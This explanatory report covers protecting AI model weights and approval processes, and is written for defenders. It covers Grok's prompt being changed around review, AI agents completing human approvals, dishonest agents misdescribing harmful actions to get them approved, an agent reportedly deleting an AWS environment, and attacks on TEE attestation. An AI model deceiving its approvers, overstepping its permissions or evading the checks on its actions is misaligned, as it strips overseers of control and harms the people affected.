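The second dispute concerns other companies' staff. Anthropic runs its models in data centers that belong to large cloud providers, including Amazon and Google. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. His argument had four steps:

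1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. The cloud providers are themselves large companies that could field such teams, and some of them compete with Anthropic.
3. They control the buildings and the machines on which the models run, so their people can reach hardware that is processing the weights.
4. Anthropic probably can't stop a capable team with that kind of access from extracting the weights.

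Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including those of cloud providers, and had made no exceptions. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

The reply answers the charge that Anthropic exempted its cloud providers. It is a weaker answer to the fourth step of the critics' argument, that the protections would fail at those providers even if Anthropic applied them in full. The draft Level 5 standard partly supports the critics on this point, since it found that commercial chip suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist. An attacker would still need to get past the provider's own guards and records, and probably to work unnoticed on several machines at once, because a large model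 rarely fits on one.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as an insider. If a technician at a cloud provider is a sophisticated insider, Anthropic's policy excludes him and the company may be in full compliance, but its promise doesn't cover a large group of people whom it did not hire and cannot dismiss. If he isn't an insider, the company has promised to withstand someone who can open the machine without a colleague's approval. Nobody outside the companies can settle the matter without a test that Anthropic and its providers agree to.

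### The changes to Grok's instructions

Two of the best-documented misuses of an administrator's power at an AI developer happened at xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, and neither involved theft.

In February 2025, users asked Grok to reveal its standing instructions and found one to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out. By his account, one employee could change Grok's public responses without having to bypass any safeguard.

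On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's instructions again, and Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for such changes by then, but acknowledged that it "was circumvented in this incident".

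xAI did not say who had made the change or how that person got around the review. There are two common ways. A review rule may be only a custom, which an employee can ignore. Or the software may enforce it for changes that pass through the usual channel, while an administrator can still edit the live system directly or switch the rule off. Adding reviewers would help with neither.

The company promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, to staff a monitoring team around the clock, and to publish the instructions so that the public could examine every change. Publication makes a change easier to notice if the published text matches what the system is running. A person who can alter the live instructions without review may be able to leave the public copy unchanged.

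These changes would have been possible even at a company whose weights were perfectly secure. A chatbot's reply depends on its weights, its standing instructions and the user's question. Someone who changes the instructions changes the replies to millions of questions without touching the weights. The weights file keeps the same hash, and an HSM still releases the decryption key to the approved server. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help either, because a new instruction is only a few words long and enters the system rather than leaving it.

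RAND limited its report to theft and explicitly excluded protecting a model from alteration. A developer could therefore implement every measure RAND lists for weights and still be vulnerable to an incident like the one at xAI.

The remedy is to require separate approval for the instructions. A reviewer signs a hash of the exact text, and the server loads only text with a valid signature from someone other than its author. In an emergency, staff can restore the last good version without waiting for a reviewer, because it has already been signed.

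A signature would not have prevented xAI's next failure, in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that fed the chatbot and said the fault was independent of the underlying model. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI did not describe it as unauthorized. If reviewers approved it, the approval process worked as designed but the reviewers missed the problem, as one would expect from the studies of second checkers.

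### Hardware keys for the users of cyber models

In 2026 OpenAI began requiring stronger logins for users in Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives verified defenders more capable models that refuse fewer requests. A criminal who took over one of these accounts could use such a model for attacks.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, set the rule. From 1 June, individual members who use the most capable and permissive cyber models must switch on a setting called Advanced Account Security, which is optional for everyone else. It does the following:

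- It replaces the password with a passkey or a physical security key, which a false login page cannot relay (the section on login tokens explains why).
- It disables account recovery by email and text message. Users must keep a backup passkey, a second security key or a recovery key.
- It shortens login sessions, sends an alert at each new login and lets users end sessions on other devices.

OpenAI also negotiated a lower price on a pair of YubiKeys, one to leave in a laptop and one to keep as a backup. It accepts any other FIDO-compliant security key, as well as passkeys stored in software.

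A stricter rule, reportedly due on 1 September 2026, would require users of these models to have a hardware-backed passkey. OpenAI's April notice doesn't cover this rule, including which devices would qualify or whether organizations would have an alternative. Such a rule would exclude passkeys backed up to a cloud account, and OpenAI could enforce it by checking each device's attestation.

The recovery rule may be the strongest part of the setting. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore these accounts, so an attacker cannot get in by claiming to have lost a key. But a user who loses every key and backup also loses the account permanently.

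One objection to such a rule is that much security work is automated. A program that scans code overnight can't touch a security key, so its owner has to log in beforehand and leave it a session or other credential that works unattended. That credential is then an easier target for attackers than the login the rule protects.

Attackers can still steal sessions. OpenAI's notice doesn't specify the length of the shorter sessions, and the alerts may not help, because an attacker with a stolen session doesn't need to log in again. One of the two discounted keys is also meant to stay in the laptop, where malware can wait until the user touches the key and use that touch to approve an attacker's request.

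Cost is a minor objection for a company but a larger one for a volunteer who looks for flaws in free software. As long as software passkeys are acceptable, a recent phone is enough. A rule requiring hardware tokens may add the price of two devices, plus shipping and customs in countries where few shops sell them. Researchers in poorer countries, whose hospitals and banks also need defending, would be most affected.

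Organizations may instead attest to OpenAI that their own login system uses phishing-resistant authentication. This is sensible for a large company that already issues security keys to its staff, since a second set would be wasteful. But OpenAI may or may not check the attestation, whereas an individual's login fails without the right device.

None of these objections is a good reason to keep passwords on these accounts. The ones about automation and session theft do show that the rule is incomplete, and the others show that it should come with help for people who can't easily comply.

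The requirement protects a customer's account but does not add a second person to approve requests. A verified defender who decides to attack a hospital can log in with a genuine key and ask the model for help without anyone else's agreement. The only safeguards against this are the vetting that admitted him, the model's remaining refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. The requirement also does not apply to OpenAI's own administrators, whose access to the weights falls under the internal controls described earlier.

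### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The requirement has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include both insiders and outsiders. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

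The code's measures for unreleased weights overlap with RAND's lower and middle levels. They include a register of every place the weights are stored, strong encryption with the keys in protected hardware, and multi-factor login for a limited list of authorized people, which the company must review regularly. Companies must also run background checks on employees who could reach the weights, and have outsiders test their security. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The list emphasizes logins, encryption and screening much more than approval by a second person.

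The security commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. RAND similarly remarked that there is no point in guarding copies of a public file.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. This provision covers tampering with the weights as well as theft, but it does not cover an employee's changes to a chatbot's instructions.

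The California law lets companies choose their own controls, but the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. Enforcement has so far focused on risks other than the security of model weights. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the suit alleges 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its models.

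A law of this kind makes a stated control more credible, because a developer that promises multi-party approval and then lets an administrator act alone has broken the law. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A framework that promises only "multi-party approval" is harder to check and harder to violate than one that specifies two approvers, a hardware token for each and a separate signature for every export.

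## Approvals when an AI agent makes the request, 2025 to 2026

Frameworks that include multi-party approval are usually written as if every party were a person. By 2026 an AI agent might write an engineer's export request while another agent handled her colleague's messages. An agent on the colleague's computer may be able to reach the inbox that receives his login codes, the chat where he answers requests or the screen where he reads them. An outside attacker would have to break into each of these, but people often give an agent access to make it useful.

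In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes completed approvals meant for people. Companies try to prevent this by limiting an agent's permissions, confining it to a sandbox and filtering what it reads. These defenses often work, but they depend on software that a capable agent might get around. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore asked whether an approval could still be trusted if an agent had taken over the whole computer.

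### Approving an action on a computer the agent controls

The model has three parties: a human, a platform and a service. The human decides whether an action should happen. The platform is the computer she uses, and the agent controls all of it. The service carries out the actions that need approval, such as releasing a checkpoint, and is assumed to be honest. The human can reach the service only through the platform, so the agent can read, alter, withhold or invent any message between them.

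An approval protocol in this setting must be both complete and approval-binding. It is complete if the service accepts an action whenever an honest human approves it and nobody interferes. It is approval-binding if nobody can make the service accept an action that the human has not seen and approved. Both properties are necessary because a useless service could be complete by accepting every action, or approval-binding by refusing every action.

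Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no protocol among these three parties can have both properties. Suppose a protocol is complete. Its instructions must tell the human what to send to approve a request. The agent sees everything she would see, so it can follow the same instructions and send the service exactly what a willing human would have sent. Because the protocol is complete, the service accepts, even though the human never saw the request. Adding another confirmation doesn't help, since the agent can give that one too.

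The proof assumes that the human and the service start with no shared secret. A password agreed on in advance would delay the agent only until the human typed it into the computer.

The solution is to add a fourth party, called a trusted entity, that the agent doesn't control. This is usually a device the human carries, but it could also be protected hardware inside the same computer or a bank branch the human visits.

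A trusted entity, here called the device, is necessary but not sufficient for secure approval. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that a secure protocol exists if and only if the device also has a protected channel to the human and another to the service. Each channel can work in either direction. The device can show the human something the agent can't read, or the human can give the device an answer the agent can't forge. The service can send the device a secret, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge. Without a protected channel to the human, the agent can impersonate the human to the device, and without one to the service, it can impersonate the device to the service.

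A private screen is enough for the human's channel, even if her only keyboard belongs to the compromised laptop. The device shows her the request with a new random code, and she types the code into the laptop if she approves. The agent can now read the code, but the device has recorded it for that one request and will not sign anything else in return. (The proof treats codes as impossible to guess, so a real six-digit code would also need a limit on wrong tries.)

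The channel between the device and the service usually depends on attestation. A new device creates a key pair and sends the public key to the service through the agent's platform, so the service can't verify from the key alone whether it came from the device or the agent. With attestation, the device's hardware signs a statement, traceable to its manufacturer, that it created the key. A company could instead register the device in person at a desk the agent can't reach.

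All of this assumes that the human wants to stay in control, but someone who is tired of approving requests may prefer to give the agent the means to approve them. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol strong if it also prevents this, which requires a key that even its owner cannot copy out of the device. With a strong protocol, the owner can't later blame her agent for a signature. The researchers suggest that companies could use such signatures as evidence of the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, although a signature doesn't show that anyone paid attention.

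### Which devices qualify

The table lists their verdicts on devices people might use. "Strong" means the device works even if its owner wants to delegate, and "weak" means it works only if the owner is honest.

| Device | Trusted display | Input the agent can't operate | Key the service can verify | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a login token with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
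| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger wallet using a key its owner can restore from a recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Countersign, a phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Phone app that asks the user to approve a prompt | Yes | Yes, with a fingerprint or face scan | No | Fails |
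| Codes from an app, a text message or an email | No | No | No | Fails |

Most devices people already own fail. Banks and companies issue the Talisman to their own customers, and the Ledger entry describes what the hardware could do with an app that Ledger does not currently supply.

The prompt app fails only because the service can't verify its key. Breckenridge and colleagues used Duo Mobile as their example and made favorable assumptions about several points they couldn't check. The Android version could reach the strong level if a company trusted Duo to verify each phone's key, show the exact request and report the answer honestly, but the company would have no signature to show anyone else.

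The security key's failure is the most important, because the key is the best protection against false login pages. It fails because it has no screen to show what a touch approves. IBM, Yubico and the login company Auth0 still propose using it to approve agents' actions. Kaul, an IBM partner who co-wrote the announcement, says a request such as a $500,000 transfer goes to the decision maker through a channel separate from the agent, and the decision maker approves it by touching a YubiKey.

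Whether this works depends on where the decision maker reads the request, which the announcement hardly discusses. A phone that the agent can't reach supplies the trusted display that the YubiKey lacks, but if he reads the request on the computer where the agent runs, the agent can change what he sees. Kodathala and colleagues also point out that approval under the underlying standard produces an access token, not the user's signature on the details. The touch therefore doesn't by itself leave proof that he approved $500,000 for that vendor.

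### A phone as the trusted device

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that an ordinary Android phone or iPhone can meet the conditions. Its core is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each version of the app.

When a user enrolls, the phone's secure hardware creates a signing key that cannot leave it. The phone sends the public key to the service with an attestation that traces back to Google or Apple. The service checks that the genuine app created the key and, on Android, that the operating system is unmodified. For each approval, the app shows the request and asks for a fingerprint or face scan. The sensor sends the result to the secure hardware rather than to the app, so another program can't fake the scan. The secure hardware then uses the key to sign the exact text on the screen.

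The phone's operating system is the weakest part because it connects what the screen shows to what the key signs. An Android feature removed this dependence by having an isolated part of the processor draw and sign the prompt. Google deprecated the feature because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.

On iPhones, Apple's attestation doesn't show whether someone has modified the operating system, and the app, rather than the hardware, confirms that every signature requires a scan. Attestation also covers a phone's state only at the time of the check. On Android, Countersign requests a new check with each approval, but that check can miss tampering after the phone last started. On iPhones, Countersign runs the check only at enrollment.

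The prototype also cannot recover a lost key, so a user who loses her phone would have to enroll again. Breckenridge and colleagues did not model whether approvers pay attention, so a coworker who approves every request without reading it would pass every check they describe.

### A gateway that carries out only what the person signed

Kodathala and colleagues worked on the same problem in software. They first examined ten packages that developers use to build agents. Most of the packages can pause an agent until someone approves. The researchers were able to test eight for whether an action could change between approval and execution, and in four it could. They also tested seven for a limit on how many approvals an agent could request in one run, and none had one.

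Their own design, called ASU, moves the decision to a gateway on a separate computer. The agent has no direct access to email, files or payments and must ask the gateway to act. A request then goes through six steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants, with an explanation if it has one.
2. The gateway rewrites the action in a standard form and computes its digest, which is a hash of the result. The explanation is not part of the standard form.
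3. The gateway checks its policy, which may allow the action, refuse it or require approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the action and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens a page that the gateway sends directly to his phone. The page describes the stored action, and a separate box marked as untrusted contains the agent's explanation.
5. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a number used only once.
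6. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and carries out the action it stored in step 3.

Without a standard form, two programs might list the recipient and the file in different orders and get different digests for the same email. The gateway also rejects any field it doesn't recognize, so the agent can't attach something that the description leaves out.

Step 5 ties the approval to one action, just as European rules tie a code to one payment. Step 6 prevents the agent from redefining the action. If the agent sends a version whose digest differs from the stored one, the gateway does not run anything.

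Kodathala and colleagues used an automated proof tool to check that the gateway never carries out an action the user has not approved. The proof depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the gateway's description rather than the agent's explanation, only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and the page shows the same action that the passkey signs. When they removed any one of these, the tool found a way for the protection to fail. The second assumption, like attestation in Breckenridge and colleagues' work, establishes whose key the service has accepted. ASU meets it with a one-time enrollment link that the user receives through a separate channel.

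### How well the gateway worked

Kodathala and colleagues used programs in place of human approvers in their trials. The programs ranged from one that compared every detail with the user's task to one that often approved without looking. The results show how the design would behave with people if they acted like those programs.

Binding gave the clearest result. When an approval named only a session, a dishonest agent could always get a different action carried out afterward, but it never could with the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues say they expected this result, which follows almost directly from the design.

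The effect of the display depended on the approver. In 609 test cases, the agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. An approver who compared what he saw with the task let 54 percent of the harmful actions through when the agent wrote the description, and 3 percent when the gateway did, all of them actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone. An approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen let 54 percent through in both cases. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5 percent. An approver should therefore judge an agent's request before reading its explanation, as with an engineer's request.

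The gateway also lets a user approve similar actions in advance, within limits on their number, size and duration. In one scenario, an agent tried to extend this permission to a new recipient. A simulated approver who read the description but sometimes missed details let the attempt through 20 percent of the time when judging each request, and never after granting a limited permission. For a careless approver, granting permission in advance raised the rate from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless approval also covered the later actions.

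Repeated requests remained a serious problem. The gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits off, an agent that kept asking always got a harmful action past the simulated human. With them on, it still succeeded between 45 and 60 percent of the time. As an illustration, if an approver wrongly accepts one harmful request in five, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Stricter limits would reduce the number of attempts, but making each attempt less likely to succeed requires a more careful approver.

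### Language models as approvers

A company could also have a language model review the requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked suspicious. Each model saw the user's original task and either the agent's description of the action or the gateway's.

The models refused 30 percent of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the gateway's. Every model improved, and the worst went from 13 to 90 percent. In one case, all 15 models approved an email when they read the agent's account of it, which left out a recipient, and all 15 refused it when they read the gateway's. More skill would not have helped them with the agent's account, because it lacked the information they needed to refuse.

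The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless near misses when given the gateway's description, compared with none when given the agent's. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text where a message or file would normally go. The models cited the placeholder text in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2 percent.

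Even a wrongful refusal rate of a few percent can matter when most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A model that catches 98 percent of those and wrongly refuses 16 percent of the rest will refuse about 168 requests, of which 158 are harmless. If it wrongly refuses only 2 percent of the rest, it will refuse about 30, of which 20 are harmless. The harmless requests in the test were chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary ones should cause fewer mistakes. Someone has to review the refusals and may start to overrule them out of habit.

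The 98 percent is probably better than a company could expect in practice. The test used a small set of prepared requests, and the models did worst, at 88 percent, when the agent had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the automated reviewer in Claude Code missed 17 percent of the real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary ones. Anthropic said the reviewer was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It later reported that the reviewer had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, but few users review approval prompts carefully.

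Unlike a person, a model that reviews requests doesn't get tired after 50 of them, but its judgment may not be independent of the agent's. If a company uses the same model to make and approve requests, one fault in training could lead the agent to propose a harmful action and the approver to accept it. Kodathala and colleagues used a script rather than a model as the dishonest agent, so they didn't test this. For an export of weights, a model could refuse a request before it reaches the human approver, but its approval should not replace the human's.

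### Whether the second device is necessary

The two papers seem to disagree. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that an approval needs a trusted device. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on their phone with approval in a confirmation window that trusted code drew on the agent's own computer, and found no measurable benefit from the phone. The phone and the window gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone version let users approve similar actions in advance.

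The proof and the experiments rest on different assumptions about the computer. In the proof, the agent controls everything on it, including the screen. In the experiments, the agent was dishonest but never interfered with the confirmation window. The window was therefore out of the agent's reach, which made it what Breckenridge and colleagues call a trusted entity, though it was inside the same machine. The experiments compared two trusted displays and found them equally good, which doesn't contradict a proof that at least one is necessary. Kodathala and colleagues make this point themselves, and justify the phone by the possibility that an agent takes over its host.

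A company thus has to judge how likely that is. Suppose a trusted display lets 3 percent of harmful requests through, and that a display on the laptop lets all of them through once the agent controls the laptop. If that happens in one case in 100, the laptop's overall figure is about 4 percent, and a separate phone hardly improves on it. If it happens in one case in five, the figure is about 22 percent, while the phone's remains 3 percent. (Only the 3 percent comes from the experiments, and it describes an ideal approver.)

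An AI developer should plan for something closer to the second case, because its engineers work with the most capable agents available, sometimes before anyone knows what those agents can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Unlike the window in the experiments, the phone also provides a signature that an investigator can check later.

A separate phone protects the approval but not the machine that acts on it. Both papers assume that the agent can't tamper with the service or gateway. Breckenridge and colleagues call the infrastructure that runs advanced models an open problem because an agent there may be able to control the checks on its own actions. They suggest starting with a service isolated from the agent, for example in protected hardware.

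### The AWS disruption of December 2025

An agent that already has permission to act doesn't need to interfere with an approval. In December 2025 a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. On 20 February 2026 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and according to the report it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack, a technology news site, said the newspaper had cited four Amazon employees.

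Amazon publicly disputed this account. It attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization before acting unless the user changes the setting. It is unclear from Amazon's account whether the engineer approved this change or had turned off the requests. Any request would have gone to the engineer already using Kiro, so it would not have involved anyone else.

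The two sides mostly disagree about blame. The agent could do the damage because the role was too broad, and its choice, if the newspaper's sources are right, explains the form the damage took. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. But an engineer may hold broad permissions for years because she rarely needs the dangerous ones and knows which they are. Those permissions become riskier when she lends them to software that may judge differently.

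Amazon's remedies addressed access and included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer. If the review covers only the granting of access, it leaves the same gap as DigiNotar's smartcard, and closing that gap would require separate approval for each deletion.

### Keys the agent never holds

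At AWS the agent used its operator's role. Many other agents use passwords and access tokens copied from their users, often stored in ordinary files. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of 5,205 open-source connectors between agents and other services. Of these, 88 percent needed credentials and 53 percent relied on fixed keys or tokens.

Ganesan's proposal, published in November 2026, gives the agent its own permissions but no keys. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. The agent can request an action, but only the authenticator can sign the request. The software that runs the agent, rather than the model, supplies the service's address, much as a browser does for a security key. If the model is tricked into contacting a false site, therefore, no key will work there.

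A person sets the limits in a signed document called a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, when its permission expires and which actions need fresh approval. The authenticator signs routine actions based on the mandate alone. For a high-risk action, it sends a summary to a named person's own device, and that person's passkey signs a hash of the exact action. The service checks both signatures before it grants access. For example, an engineer could sign one mandate that lets an agent read training logs for a week but requires the engineer to approve each export.

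An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, but only with the same or narrower permissions. The authenticator also keeps a signed record of everything it approves or refuses. An administrator could switch it off, but the missing entries would show that it had stopped.

Nobody has built the full system, so its security and convenience haven't been measured, and Ganesan's security analysis is informal. Ganesan also assumes more about the host than Breckenridge and colleagues do, and doesn't claim the design would withstand an attacker with administrator rights on a developer's machine. Such an attacker could defeat the check on which program is asking for a signature. He couldn't copy the keys but could use them for anything the mandate allows without fresh approval. High-risk actions would still be protected if the person approved them on a phone, but much less so if she used a passkey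 on the same laptop.

People can also write a mandate too broadly. A mandate would have helped at AWS only if someone had written it more carefully than Amazon defined the engineer's role, and had listed deletion among the actions that need fresh approval. The design requires a named person to approve a high-risk action, but that person can be the agent's user, so a malicious engineer could approve her own agent's request to export the weights. To prevent that, the company would have to name a colleague as the approver and stop the engineer from changing the mandate.

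## A complete three-part scheme for an AI developer, as of late 2026

No AI developer is known to have published a procedure that requires a hardware token, a cryptographic key and human approval for every export of model weights. The procedure below combines parts from standards, commercial services and research designs, and nobody has tested these parts together.

### One export from request to release

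The engineer again wants to send a checkpoint to a partner's data center for testing.

1. She fills in a form with fixed fields: the operation, the hash of the checkpoint file, the destination and an expiry time. A release service puts the fields into a standard form and computes their digest, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does for an AI agent's requests. Her explanation is not part of the digest.
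2. The service checks the request against a policy. Google, in its handbook on secure systems, recommends that such a policy be able to answer "maybe" and ask for a further check. For exports, the policy refuses any destination that isn't on an approved list and sends everything else to two approvers.
3. The engineer touches her security key, which signs a challenge containing the digest. NIST's highest login level requires a similar deliberate act.
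4. The service sends the request to two approvers, each of whom reads it on a separate device with a trusted display. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that an approval needs such a device if an agent may control the laptop. One approver is a colleague and the other is a custodian, whom Thiergart and colleagues require for any operation on weights.
5. Each approver who agrees signs the same digest that the engineer signed. As with European payment codes, changing any field makes the signatures useless.
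6. An HSM checks that three different people on the current list made the three signatures. It then waits a day, during which security staff can cancel the export. Some cryptocurrency exchanges use a similar delay.
7. The HSM marks the request as used, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does, and sends an entry to a log that none of the participants administers. NIST's rule on separation of duties calls for this division.
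8. Once the log confirms the entry, the HSM encrypts the checkpoint's key so that only the destination can read it. The service copies the checkpoint, which is still encrypted, to the partner.

The HSM has to check the signatures itself, because an ordinary card quorum only switches a key on. The developer therefore needs an HSM that can run its own checking code, and must also protect that code.

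AWS already offers a service that handles part of the procedure. *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes how it holds certain actions in a customer's cloud account until a set number of approvers consent. A request expires after 24 hours, and an approver's silence counts as a refusal. If enough approvers consent, the service carries out the action with the requester's own permissions, so approval can't give the requester new powers. The service covers only the actions on AWS's list.

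The log in step 7 has to survive a participant who wants to delete an entry. One method is to include in each entry a hash of everything before it:

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, entry *n*)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the log should send its latest hash every few minutes to someone that administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. The system also has to write the entry before it releases the key, because otherwise an attacker could take the key and then cut the connection to the log.

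### Releasing a key only to approved software

Step 8 gives the partner's data center a usable key, which would normally let the people who run its servers read the weights. Attestation-gated key release is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until hardware proves that approved software is running.

The hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software loaded into it. The processor then signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

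*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how the weights' decryption key reaches the TEE. The host copies the encrypted weights into the TEE, which can't decrypt them yet. The TEE creates a temporary key pair, obtains a signed statement containing its measurement and the temporary public key, and sends the statement to a key service. The service checks the measurement against those it has approved. If it matches one, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so an administrator who intercepts the reply can't decrypt it.

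Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the protection has to cover those chips and their connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs themselves. Each GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

For the export to the partner, the approvers can sign the measurement of the software that will run there. The HSM then releases the key only to a TEE that reports this measurement, so the approvers no longer have to trust the partner's administrators not to access the weights.

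Whoever controls the key service has to be trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights and edit the policy so that he can decrypt them. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer must protect its keys and check attestations correctly, which is difficult. A key service inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) creates the key there and keeps it there, and they read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until the TEE needs to decrypt the weights.

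Attestation shows which software the machine loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's TEEs, points out that attestation doesn't show that the software is correct. If approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, its measurement will still match. An intruder could also tamper with the software during the build, so that it differs from the source code that people reviewed. To defend against this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and compare the results. They also warn developers to remove retired software from the approved list, because an attacker could otherwise load an old version with a known flaw, and the key service would accept its measurement.

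### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protection, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for weights that leave the developer's servers. The manifest is a file that names the weights and lists the measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

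According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the key service issues a new challenge for each request, and the hardware's signed statement must include that challenge. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds.

The public demonstration proves much less. It runs the key service and the protected software in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check whether the reference code follows the rules, but they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique reports that when he ran the code, it released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. He acknowledges that this self-test doesn't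 show that the hardware keeps anything secret.

Siddique also warns that if approved software has a function for exporting weights, attestation leaves that function in place, so reviewers have to look for it in the code. This warning applies to every scheme of this kind.

### Attacks on the chips

The manifest relies on the manufacturer's signing keys staying inside the chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that the keys may not stay there. They placed a device between a server's memory and its socket to record the encrypted data passing through. The device cost less than $1,000 in secondhand parts, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

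The attack works because current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. The researchers built a dictionary of these encrypted values and used it to follow an Intel processor while it signed an attestation. They recovered a secret attestation key from one signature and could then sign false attestations on any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU work with no protection.

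A developer can't stop this just by guarding its own building, because an attacker could buy a server of an approved type, extract its key at home and use the key to pose as a protected machine. Chuang and colleagues therefore describe a stricter rule that releases secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places. In the export, the approvers would sign a list of the partner's processors as well as the software's measurement. The partner must also keep attackers away from those processors, because the same device can extract other secrets directly from memory.

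According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack in this way, but removing the main cause requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update couldn't change the memory encryption in existing chips. An AI developer that exports weights in 2026 must therefore count the partner's guards and locks as part of the scheme.

### Should anyone have access to the weights?

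If software can load a model without showing anyone its weights, a developer could remove all human access to them. A blackmailed administrator couldn't hand over the weights because she couldn't decrypt them, and neither could an AI agent that took over her laptop. Tired approvers would do less harm because none of their approvals could release the weights. Staff could still use the model through the kind of restricted interface that RAND proposed.

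Amazon set a precedent in cloud computing by designing its Nitro servers so that its own operators can't reach customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside firm has examined that claim. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that a company may want to keep the weights even from itself, starting with the first training run. It could train the model inside a TEE, or train it on heavily protected servers and destroy every unencrypted copy as soon as it has encrypted the finished model.

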